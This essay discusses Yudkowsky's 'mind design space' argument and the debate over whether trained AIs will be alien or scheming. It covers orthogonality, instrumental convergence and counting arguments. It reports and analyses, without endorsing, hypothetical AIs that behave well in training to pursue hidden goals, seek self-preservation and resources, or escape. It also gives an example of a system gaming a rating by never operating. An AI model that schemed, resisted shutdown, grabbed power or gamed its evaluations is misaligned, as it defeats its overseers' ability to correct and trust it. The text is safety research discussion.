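# The Design Space of Minds-in-General and the Alienness of AI

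## What the 2008 post says

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. Writers on AI picture it as a space in which similar designs lie close together, so any two people are near neighbours, while a person and a hypothetical alien may be very far apart. The picture became famous mostly through a short blog post published on 25 June 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used it to warn against anthropomorphism, which means predicting a non-human system by assuming that it thinks or feels as a human would. He argues that alien minds are possible and that humans are a poor guide to minds in general. Later writers have used the same picture to support a stronger claim, that the AIs people actually build will probably be alien, which needs premises the post does not contain.

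*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* opens with a question that Yudkowsky says people ask him, "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" He calls it a trick question because it presupposes that AIs form a natural class, whose members share enough structure that studying some of them teaches you about the rest. Humans do form such a class, since they all have the same brain architecture. But "AI" covers a vastly larger range of things than "human" does, and Yudkowsky compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. There is no sensible answer to the question of what non-ducks eat, because the category is too broad.

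### The map

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a spherical map of possible minds, in which all humans fit into one tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than we are but are still people in some sense we would understand. A wider volume around that holds posthuman minds, which include everything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds-in-general, including possible AIs so odd that they don't even count as posthuman.

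The sphere of minds lies within a larger space of optimization processes. An optimization process is anything that reliably steers towards a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it thinks. Natural selection, the standard example, produces wings and eyes without a plan. Yudkowsky puts its earliest, sexless form at the bottom of the larger space, outside the region of minds. He is less sure about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggests it may be a powerful optimizer that we would not recognise as a mind, since it could not recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked in the comments whether anyone had proved that.

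An earlier version of the map, in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, puts the human circle inside a slightly larger circle of all biological life and leaves out transhumans and posthumans. One reader of the 2008 post asked where cats belong. They fit in the older map's circle of biological life but have no obvious place on the newer map. The 2008 map has no scale, and neither text offers a way to measure the distance between two minds, so the small size of the human dot illustrates Yudkowsky's arguments but adds no evidence for them.

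### Clones and petunias

A day earlier, in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky had explained why the dot should be small. Complex biological machinery needs many genes working together. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each is present in ten percent of the population, independently of the others. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. The adaptation doesn't work without all six, so selection barely favours any of them. A gene that depends on another can therefore spread only once the other is nearly universal, and by the time complex machinery has evolved, every member of the species has some version of it.

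The argument comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) used it in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* to explain how each person can be genetically unique while all people have the same complex psychological adaptations. In Yudkowsky's example, one bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He concludes that Einstein and a village idiot must have had very nearly the same brain design. He allows one exception, a difference between the sexes, where selection acts in opposite directions.

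Some readers thought Yudkowsky had overstated this. One pointed out that a gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as the new gene does no harm to the rest. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but may still be enough. The same reader noted that some variants are advantageous only while rare, so selection neither makes them universal nor removes them. These are fair corrections to his word "necessarily", but they barely change the map, because members of a species with many stable personality types would still share most of their brain machinery.

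The same biology explains why anthropomorphism comes so easily. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, and imagining yourself in someone else's place works well when they are built like you. People do the same with minds that are not built like theirs. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories about God, or answered questions about them, they described someone who was in one place at a time and did one task after another. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Because Uncomp was fictional and the study dates from 1996, the result is more about how people imagine an AI than how they judge one they use every day.

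In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes two mistakes people make when predicting what an AI would do. One is to ask what you would do in the AI's place and expect the AI to do the same. The other is to imagine the AI doing something, think of reasons you wouldn't do it, and conclude that no such mind could exist, as if a ghost in the machine would read the source code and reject it.

Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia, because the designs need not have inherited anything from a common ancestor. You and the petunia both inherited ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that makes the cell's chemical fuel. It is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and it has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it that almost any mutation would break something.

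Phil Goetz, in a comment under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, accepted that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected the post's argument for this. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life on Earth is a great many different things made from roughly the same Lego. He then rewrote the passage as an argument about world literature. Every English document contains the word "the", which has not changed much since the seventeenth century; therefore any two works from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. The parody works because nobody compares literature by counting words like "the", and a protein that two organisms share is hardly a better measure of how similarly they think.

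Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that the example shows why living things form a natural class and AI designs don't: evolution locks early parts in place, and engineers are under no such constraint. Someone else asked why two foreign books couldn't differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu, and got the reply that they could, but usually don't. I think that reply is the best part of the exchange. Yudkowsky wrote "might", and the defence of that word succeeds because nothing in their ancestry forces two AIs to be alike. But two systems could still end up similar without a common ancestor if they learned from the same data or if engineers built them for the same job, and the petunia example doesn't help us decide how often that happens.

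### Two to the trillionth power

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. He considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are about 2 to the trillionth power possible specifications, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. Many of them wouldn't specify a mind, but the exact figure isn't important. The claim "all minds do X" is false if even one mind doesn't, so it has something like 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, while the claim "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. He concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no mind does.

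The post is sound as advice about claims that use "all" or "no", but it doesn't give the probability that a mind somebody builds will have a particular trait. One possible mind that never gets bored is enough to refute a philosopher's claim that every mind gets bored. It doesn't tell an engineer whether the system he is about to switch on will get bored, because that design might be one no engineer would ever find, or one his method produces every time. He needs to know how his method picks designs out of the space. Whether the sheer number of possible minds can substitute for that knowledge is a separate dispute with its own literature. Yudkowsky later conceded the general principle in a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib, where he agreed that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter.

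Writers can easily slide from one kind of claim to the other. In October 2009 Zack M. Davis wrote an entry on mind design space for the wiki of LessWrong (2009), the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's posts. The entry lists things you can safely assume about a stranger, such as standard emotions and the use of language, and adds that you can't expect them of "a random alien or AI". The word "random" assumes a probability distribution over minds, which the 2008 argument never supplied.

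The word "chances" is also a problem, because it makes the specifications sound like lottery tickets. A reader who commented some months later pointed out that the argument works if X depends on a single bit of the specification, since flipping that bit gives a counterexample, but that higher-level properties can behave quite differently. For example, no mind of a trillion bits can predict, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. This generalisation has 2 to the trillionth power chances to fail and is still true. The same limit applies to every program, mind or not, so the commenter added an example meant to apply to minds in particular. No mind stays in exactly the same state whatever input it gets, while rocks arguably do.

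Any property that follows from being a mind at all will hold for every possible mind, however many there are. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes that the space contains a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property you care to imagine. The disagreement is over how many properties follow from being a mind. A later commenter thought many did, and expected increasingly intelligent minds to converge on curiosity, altruism and even something like Buddhahood. Yudkowsky's side of the debate came to rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

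Early readers reasonably complained that the post doesn't make clear what a mind is, which we need to know before we can say what follows from being one. One reader gathered from the post that minds are optimization processes, and that the human brain counts as a mind, evolution doesn't, and AIXI may or may not. Beyond that, the reader had only Yudkowsky's hunches to go on, and suggested dropping the word. Another reader asked for some reason to believe that the space of minds exists. The answer was that it exists as a useful abstraction, like the set of all integers. That is a fair reply, but "mind" lacks the agreed definition that "integer" has.

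Yudkowsky anticipated one version of this objection. His closing lines mock the person who declares that anything which doesn't do it their way is "by definition" not a mind. The mockery is fair, but he excludes natural selection from the region of minds himself, so he must have a reason. Every mind on his map has whatever he thinks natural selection lacks, and that would be a true generalisation about all minds.

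### Before and after the post

Yudkowsky wrote about "minds-in-general" before 2008, in a paper on the structure of general intelligence (Yudkowsky, 2002). The idea of a space of minds dates back at least to 1984, when the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" with a quite different aim. According to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman proposed that several disciplines work together to survey what different minds can do, then explain the results by the kinds of virtual machine (roughly, software architecture) that produce them. He thought the space had many discontinuities, and he preferred comparing systems in detail to sorting the universe into minds and non-minds. His questions included whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model others, and whether it has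 motives about its own motives.

Yudkowsky treats the space of possible minds as a reason to distrust generalisations about minds, whereas Sloman wanted to explore it until he could make good ones. Sloman kept at this for decades, and in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* he still urges researchers to look beyond adult humans and to study, and try to build, many kinds of mind. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) borrows Sloman's phrase from the 1980s to ask how consciousness is distributed across the space, and whether a system could be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. The synopsis of a talk from AISB (2026), the British society for AI research, connects the two traditions by recommending a map of the space that doesn't put humans first, partly to guard against anthropomorphising AI.

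In 2014, Yampolskiy took the word "space" literally and proved things about the space of minds. He treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits and so can be read as a whole number. Minds are therefore countable and could be listed in order. There are infinitely many of them, because a mind whose favorite number is N can be copied with the favorite number changed to N+1, and this can be repeated forever. An ordered list has a first entry, so there is a smallest mind, but there is no largest unless physics imposes one. A simple procedure could generate the whole list by going through the integers and keeping those that encode minds, but Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program is a mind, so Yampolskiy puts an arbitrary time limit on the test. He also argues that some minds must always remain beyond full human understanding, since a human brain has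 finitely many states and some minds have far more.

These proofs are correct given their assumptions, but a count of minds can mean very little. Applying the favorite-number trick to a software copy of a human being produces infinitely many minds, every one of them human in all but a trivial respect. Yampolskiy calls human minds a small subset of the landscape, of constant size, but he is comparing the roughly 100 billion people who have actually lived with all possible minds. The number of possible humans is infinite too. He still expects "intellectology", his name for the new science of minds, to highlight the inhumanity of most possible minds and the danger of putting them in charge of us. He leaves it to the new field to work out how probability is distributed over the space.

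## The case that AI will be alien

People who expect AI to be alien base their case on more than the map of minds. They first warn about how we predict other minds, then argue that a very intelligent system could want almost anything, and finally forecast what systems today's methods will produce. Each step needs a premise that the previous one doesn't supply, so a reader can accept the warning and still reject the forecast.

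### The monster and the torn dress

Covers of early science fiction magazines often showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, a post collected on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says the aliens never go after men in torn shirts, and asks why they would want the women. An alien with a different kind of body and evolutionary history should find a woman about as attractive as we find a giant beetle.

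Yudkowsky thinks people assume that bug-eyed monsters would desire women without ever reasoning that all minds work alike. The artist probably never asked how the woman looked to the alien. He found her attractive and treated that as a fact about her, like her height or weight. In Yudkowsky's programming terms, the brain stores a value called Woman.sexiness, with no entry for who is looking. But attractiveness, unlike height, also depends on the mind that sees her, so a different mind may not find her attractive. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy. He was mostly concerned with people who treat a probability as a property of an object, when it describes what somebody knows about the object.

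Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version the artist does imagine being the alien, but he keeps his own tastes, so desire for a woman feels natural to him, while desire for a pine tree or a bag of pasta would have felt absurd. This mistake is harder to fix than the one in the original post, where the artist forgot about the alien's mind and only has to remember it. Here he has to notice which of his own tastes he gave the alien. Both accounts are guesses, since nobody interviewed the artists, who also had to sell magazines to human readers.

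Some people predict that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge on us. Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI is likely to destroy humanity, but they reject this argument because it assumes that intelligence brings human emotions. They also reject the opposite habit, which they call mechanomorphism, of expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989, for example, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, called it ridiculous that a computer might take his title, because he thought no program would have intuition or imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he described as "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found such moves without any love of chess, by searching enormous numbers of positions.

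The premise so far is only that you need a separate reason to trust your own reactions as a guide to a mind that isn't built like yours. This removes a bad argument for expecting human-like AI, but AI could still turn out human-like for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to look at how people make an AI and how it behaves. For example, engineers wrote and understood Deep Blue's code, so we know it had no passion for chess without having to consider the space of possible minds.

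### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures all human minds as a tight cluster in the space of possible minds. He argues that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we judge by the range of people we know. If you laid their brains side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can greatly affect how a brain works, so the comparison is better evidence that people are alike in anatomy than in character.

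He then argues that an AI could be stranger than the monster. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and a member of a social species might resent free-riders. An AI needn't care about any of this. Its only final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever.

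The orthogonality thesis generalises these examples. Bostrom argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

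His basic reason is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on LessWrong, illustrates this with an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, without our further interest in the money.

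On David Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs never lead to action without some desire, so even a very intelligent mind could discover what is good without wanting it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that such a man could still be a brilliant planner.

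Much of this case depends on defining intelligence as planning skill, which may seem unfair to a reader who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety for a general audience, has dealt with this complaint. In Computerphile's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), he used the example of a deadly stamp-collecting machine to explain the danger of assuming that general AI will be like human intelligence. Some viewers objected that such a single-minded machine would be stupid, or that a truly intelligent one would work out right and wrong for itself.

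Miles answered them in a later video with the orthogonality thesis, placing agents on the same two axes. He argues that you can't work out what to do from facts alone. For example, snow is a reason to put on a coat only if you don't want to freeze. A goal can be stupid if it doesn't serve something else you want, but collecting stamps is the machine's final goal, so there is no further goal to judge it by. He doesn't mind if viewers decline to call the machine "intelligent", but says that if it outwits them, they will still die. In this reply, Miles stipulates the machine's goal and argues only that such a machine is possible, not that any real training method would produce one.

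The size of the space of minds makes the orthogonality thesis plausible. With so many ways to build a mind, it would be surprising if none combined great intelligence with a desire to collect stamps. But, as Turing's result about programs showed, size alone doesn't prove the thesis if intelligence and goals have some hidden connection. Bostrom therefore needs his arguments about Hume and Parfit to show that no such connection exists.

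Even if the thesis is true, it concerns only which combinations are possible. Similarly, a person of any age can love any song, but you can often guess someone's taste in music from their age. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. He also lists ways we might predict what an AI will want. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they chose, or it might inherit human motives because someone made it by copying a human brain.

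Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and makes an engineering claim, that it is probably easier to build an AI that wants only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This is most convincing if programmers have to write the goal down themselves, because a full description of human welfare would be much longer than "more digits of pi".

### From possible to probable

Yudkowsky made the forecast to a wide audience in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. When a host asked why an AI couldn't treat us like a gentle parent, Yudkowsky answered with his 2008 map of possible minds, now described as a giant sphere with all the humans in "one tiny corner". He said people are all basically the same make and model of car, painted in slightly different colours.

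He said that the sphere also contains minds as nice as humans, and nicer ones, including some kind enough to know when to leave you alone, but nobody knows how to pick one out. His forecast therefore rests on engineers' inability to select such a mind, and the sphere only illustrates how many other minds they could end up with instead.

His evidence that they can't do it comes from human evolution. For millions of generations natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the people it produced had no idea what genes were and later invented condoms. It gave us a taste for the sugar, salt and fat our ancestors needed, and now we eat ice cream, which has more of them combined than anything our ancestors could find. Engineers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent may miss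 its target even more badly than natural selection did, because natural selection at least tends to find simple solutions. He admitted he didn't know what such an AI would want. His "wild guess" was that an AI trained to predict humans might come to like human-like things that are easier to predict than real humans.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that even AIs that don't hate us would tend to kill us as a side effect if they didn't care about us at all and used the world's resources for their own ends.

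The book argues that AIs will probably have strange motives because many different motives would lead to the same behaviour in training. Another part of its supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours, and most likely a jumble of such things. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was smarter or had more control over its surroundings. An AI that likes bright colours, for example, would have no reason to stop painting when the barn was finished.

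Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but most people weren't interested. Yudkowsky and Soares asked in an online poll whether people would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar so that a million children born next year would each carry one of their chromosomes. Humans have 46 chromosomes, so in evolutionary terms the offer is worth about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent said no, and at a price of $10,000 only 30 percent said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, which is sensible, since some people may simply have distrusted the superbeing.

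They explain the friendliness of today's chatbots the same way. Many mechanisms inside the AI push its behaviour in different directions, and under present conditions they happen to balance at friendliness. If conditions change, the balance may change too, just as modern people eat very differently from their ancestors. This is the best part of the case, because nobody can train an AI under the conditions it will face once it is far more powerful than we are.

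That is a good reason to doubt that friendliness in training will last, but a weaker reason to expect an alien AI. An AI can fail to want what its trainers intended and still want something quite human. Even a young child would understand an AI that painted barns to get approving looks, and a taste for ice cream isn't very alien either. The forecast also depends on the assumption that training will mostly instil motives that people don't share.

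In the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares move quickly from the claim that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any final goal to the claim that, in practice, current methods can lead to an enormous variety of goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. The second claim needs evidence about training, because orthogonality covers only what could happen in principle.

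### What nearly every agent would want

These writers warn against generalising about minds, but they also make the broad generalisation that most agents with goals would try to survive and acquire resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent that wants something to happen in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists, and matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

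The prediction that an AI would try to survive and acquire resources looks a lot like anthropomorphism, since humans also want to live and get rich. Its proponents reply that it follows from the AI having goals and requires no survival instinct. Bostrom dislikes computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term for these tendencies, "AI drives", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do it.

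The reasoning also leads to predictions you wouldn't reach by imagining yourself as the AI. Software that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if another with the same goals keeps running. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never stop acquiring resources, because it could use them to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

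Yudkowsky and Soares do sometimes put themselves in the AI's place, but only to ask how they could get more of X if X were all they cared about, as they explain in *Taking the AI's Perspective*. They think Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, failed to do this. He argued that we should build AIs with the single goal of finding simple explanations for what they observe, and that such AIs would value humans because we produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered at a 2009 conference that the AI could do much better without us by building machines that turn a simple seed into complicated data, then reveal the seed. The exercise can't show exactly what a superintelligence would do, but it can rule out a plan when even a human can think of one that serves the AI's goal better.

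They also cite an experiment from the late 1970s, in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals with a preference for larvae, rather than eating less as one might have hoped. The experiment is a reason not to expect natural selection to find solutions we would like, though it isn't evidence about gradient descent.

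The reply succeeds, but it narrows the claim. Bostrom writes about "many intelligent agents" and doesn't say that every mind wants resources, so one contented mind wouldn't refute him. He also allows that agents with poor technology or powerful rivals may not find expansion worthwhile. The danger then depends on a further premise, that people will build agents whose goals reach into the future and are never fully satisfied. Bostrom's claim also limits how alien those agents could be. Even an AI with a bizarre final goal would seek power and protect itself for reasons that people would understand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this familiar behaviour to be what kills us.

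## Does the number of possible minds tell us which we will build?

The share of possible AI designs that are human-like doesn't determine how likely we are to build a human-like AI, because the building process may favour some designs over others. Suppose ten out of a million possible designs are human-like. If every design is equally likely, the chance of getting a human-like one is 1 in 100,000. If the process is 99,999 times as likely to produce any given human-like design as any given alien one, the chance is exactly one half, and if the factor is ten million, the chance is about 99 percent. If the process favours the alien designs instead, the chance is lower than 1 in 100,000.

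A counting argument infers from "there are more possible Xs than Ys" that "we will probably get an X". This works for lottery tickets because the organisers give every ticket the same chance, but nobody has given every possible mind the same chance of being built.

LessWrong readers discussed this question when MinibearRex (2012) reopened Yudkowsky's post in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*. One reader argued that torture as humans understand it is a tiny speck among all possible programs, so there was no need to worry yet about anyone torturing simulated people. A user called wedrifid replied that the odds of someone building such a program have almost nothing to do with how much of mind space these programs fill. Somebody might build one deliberately, or make a fairly small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI. Another user, stcredzero, pointed out that a few tens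 of thousands of researchers can produce only a limited set of AIs in the near future, though these might be spread over a large region of the space. Wedrifid's objection applies equally to counting arguments that reach alarming conclusions.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges applies the objection to the 2008 map and compares the map to an argument for creationism. Creationists calculate the odds of a working protein assembling itself by chance, get something like one in 10^150, and conclude that God must have made it. They leave out natural selection, which modifies parts that already work. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 percent similar, so getting one from the other is far easier than making either from scratch. AI developers also start from what they have, and a new AI usually resembles its predecessors.

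Gyges grants that the 2008 post may only be about what is possible, but finds the random draw in a later statement of the orthogonality thesis, which warns of a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function", or goals set by chance. Gyges also says that counting has always been the core of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case. That goes too far, since Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from how training works. A better point is that people who believe in instrumental convergence, the claim that nearly all capable agents will seek power, already accept that the space of minds has some structure, so they can't assume that none of that structure would help us.

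### Four-digit addition

The best-known attack on counting arguments is about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training only to pursue other goals later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) responds to *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. It quotes the report's argument that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well as a means to that goal. On this argument, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

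Concluding that an AI will probably be alien because there are more possible alien minds uses the same reasoning as concluding that it will probably scheme because there are more possible schemers. Any flaw in that reasoning affects both conclusions, even though the essay doesn't criticize the 2008 post and an AI could be very alien without scheming.

Belrose and Pope use the same step to conclude that we should expect training to produce a neural network that overfits, which everyone knows is false. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network that has learned the general pattern must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. On this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should be expected to find one of them.

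They count the functions that fit the training data of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add four-digit numbers. With 10,000 choices for each number, there are 100 million possible problems, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998. A function here is any rule that gives one of those 19,999 answers to each problem. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right. On any other problem, only one in 19,999 of these functions gives the correct answer, so nearly all of them get almost every other problem wrong. Yet trained networks do generalize to problems they haven't seen. Bigger networks can represent even more of the bad functions, but they usually generalize better than small ones.

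Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53 percent of new examples right, where guessing would get 50. Their settings were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent of new examples right. Ordinary training passes close to many bad solutions and still ends up at a good one. This is an example of inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

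Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead, because many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose one function's shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's. If both programs are padded to the same greater length, the first has ten more bits that can hold anything, such as comments that do nothing. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so about 2^10, or 1,024, times as many programs of that length compute the simpler function.

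In the addition example, a program that fits the training set without learning to add must store the 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits. Suppose a program that can add takes 1,000 bits. Programs that add then outnumber programs that memorize by a factor of about 2 to the 13,000th power. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn addition, which it does. The parody works against anyone who counts functions, but it doesn't refute Hubinger.

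Belrose answered that she had counted functions on purpose, and that Hubinger's case of infinitely long strings of bits has "zero relevance to deep learning". Training adjusts the numbers inside a network whose size and structure engineers have already fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the possible settings of those numbers, but that we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively.

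This is a big concession, because training selects among those settings. In an earlier talk, Hubinger had compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to Christ, who wants exactly what God wants; Martin Luther, who follows the Bible; and Blaise Pascal, who behaves because he fears punishment. He said there was essentially one Christ, more Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. But if you count settings, there are a great many Christs too, because rearranging a network's units changes its settings without changing what it does. Nobody knows whether Pascals would still outnumber Christs by that count.

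### A random chord

Belrose and Pope reject inferring probabilities from counts of possibilities, whatever is being counted. They object to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule works for dice because people make dice to be fair, but even then it depends on how you describe the outcomes. A falling die can be at any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, so it would be wrong to give every angle equal probability. The rule could also give any event a 50 percent chance, if you describe the outcomes as the event happening or not happening.

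A LessWrong post from May 2026 makes the same objection to arguments about AI goals, using a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
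- Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half nearer the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. This has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

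Each method is a valid way to draw a random chord, so the question has no answer until someone says which method to use. The chance that a random mind is friendly also depends on how the mind is drawn. You could draw at random from goals, programs or the settings of a neural network, and there is no reason to expect the same answer from all three.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method, unless you deliberately built in a lot of specific information. The post's author called this "just a counting argument about counting arguments", and gave an example from biology. Of all the possible organisms that DNA could produce with at least the intelligence of a mouse, hardly any would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain. But a selection process that reliably produces legs isn't hard to create. The commenter is right that the specific information has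 to come from somewhere. In biology it came from an environment where legs were useful, and in AI it would have to come from the training data and engineers' choices.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument than to the strict argument that Belrose and Pope quote, which he doesn't endorse. The hazy argument is that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to think training avoids them. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems quite likely. You then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have led you to guess the cinema, but that mistake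 is no reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had the evidence, and that the good news about overfitting doesn't settle whether training will produce schemers.

He is right that people who know little about training should be uncertain about what it will produce, and that Belrose and Pope don't explain how to assign probabilities in that situation. But his example makes counting look better than it is. A city has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people eat at them, so the number of restaurants is evidence of what people choose, while the number of possible goals isn't evidence of which goals training will produce.

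Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of schemers arising on their own is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference doesn't justify so low a figure, because it only removes one reason to expect schemers. They also need evidence that training avoids schemers, and they offer some briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This evidence is relevant but much too sketchy to support odds of one in a thousand. Carlsmith also points out that some arguments for scheming don't rely on the counting argument alone. For instance, an AI might acquire a goal early in training and later behave as its trainers want in order to protect that goal.

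### Whether AIs have goals to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to the most fundamental facts, the ones that explain the others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, this version would let you count goals but not behaviours, and the addition parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope therefore argue that behaviour comes first. On their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of the pattern.

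They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Although the system could be described as having the goal of avoiding lawsuits, they don't think it would start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery if it had more plans to choose from. They expect it would find plans that happen to get a good rating, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI with an internal score will plot to raise it. It is less reassuring about alien AI, because the system would be behaving very strangely even without a hidden goal.

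Carlsmith replied that goals do explain what people do. He might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and knows the flight will get him there, and an AI that plans this way would have goals in the same sense. Belrose and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. They offered this part of the essay only as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

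### Passing the test

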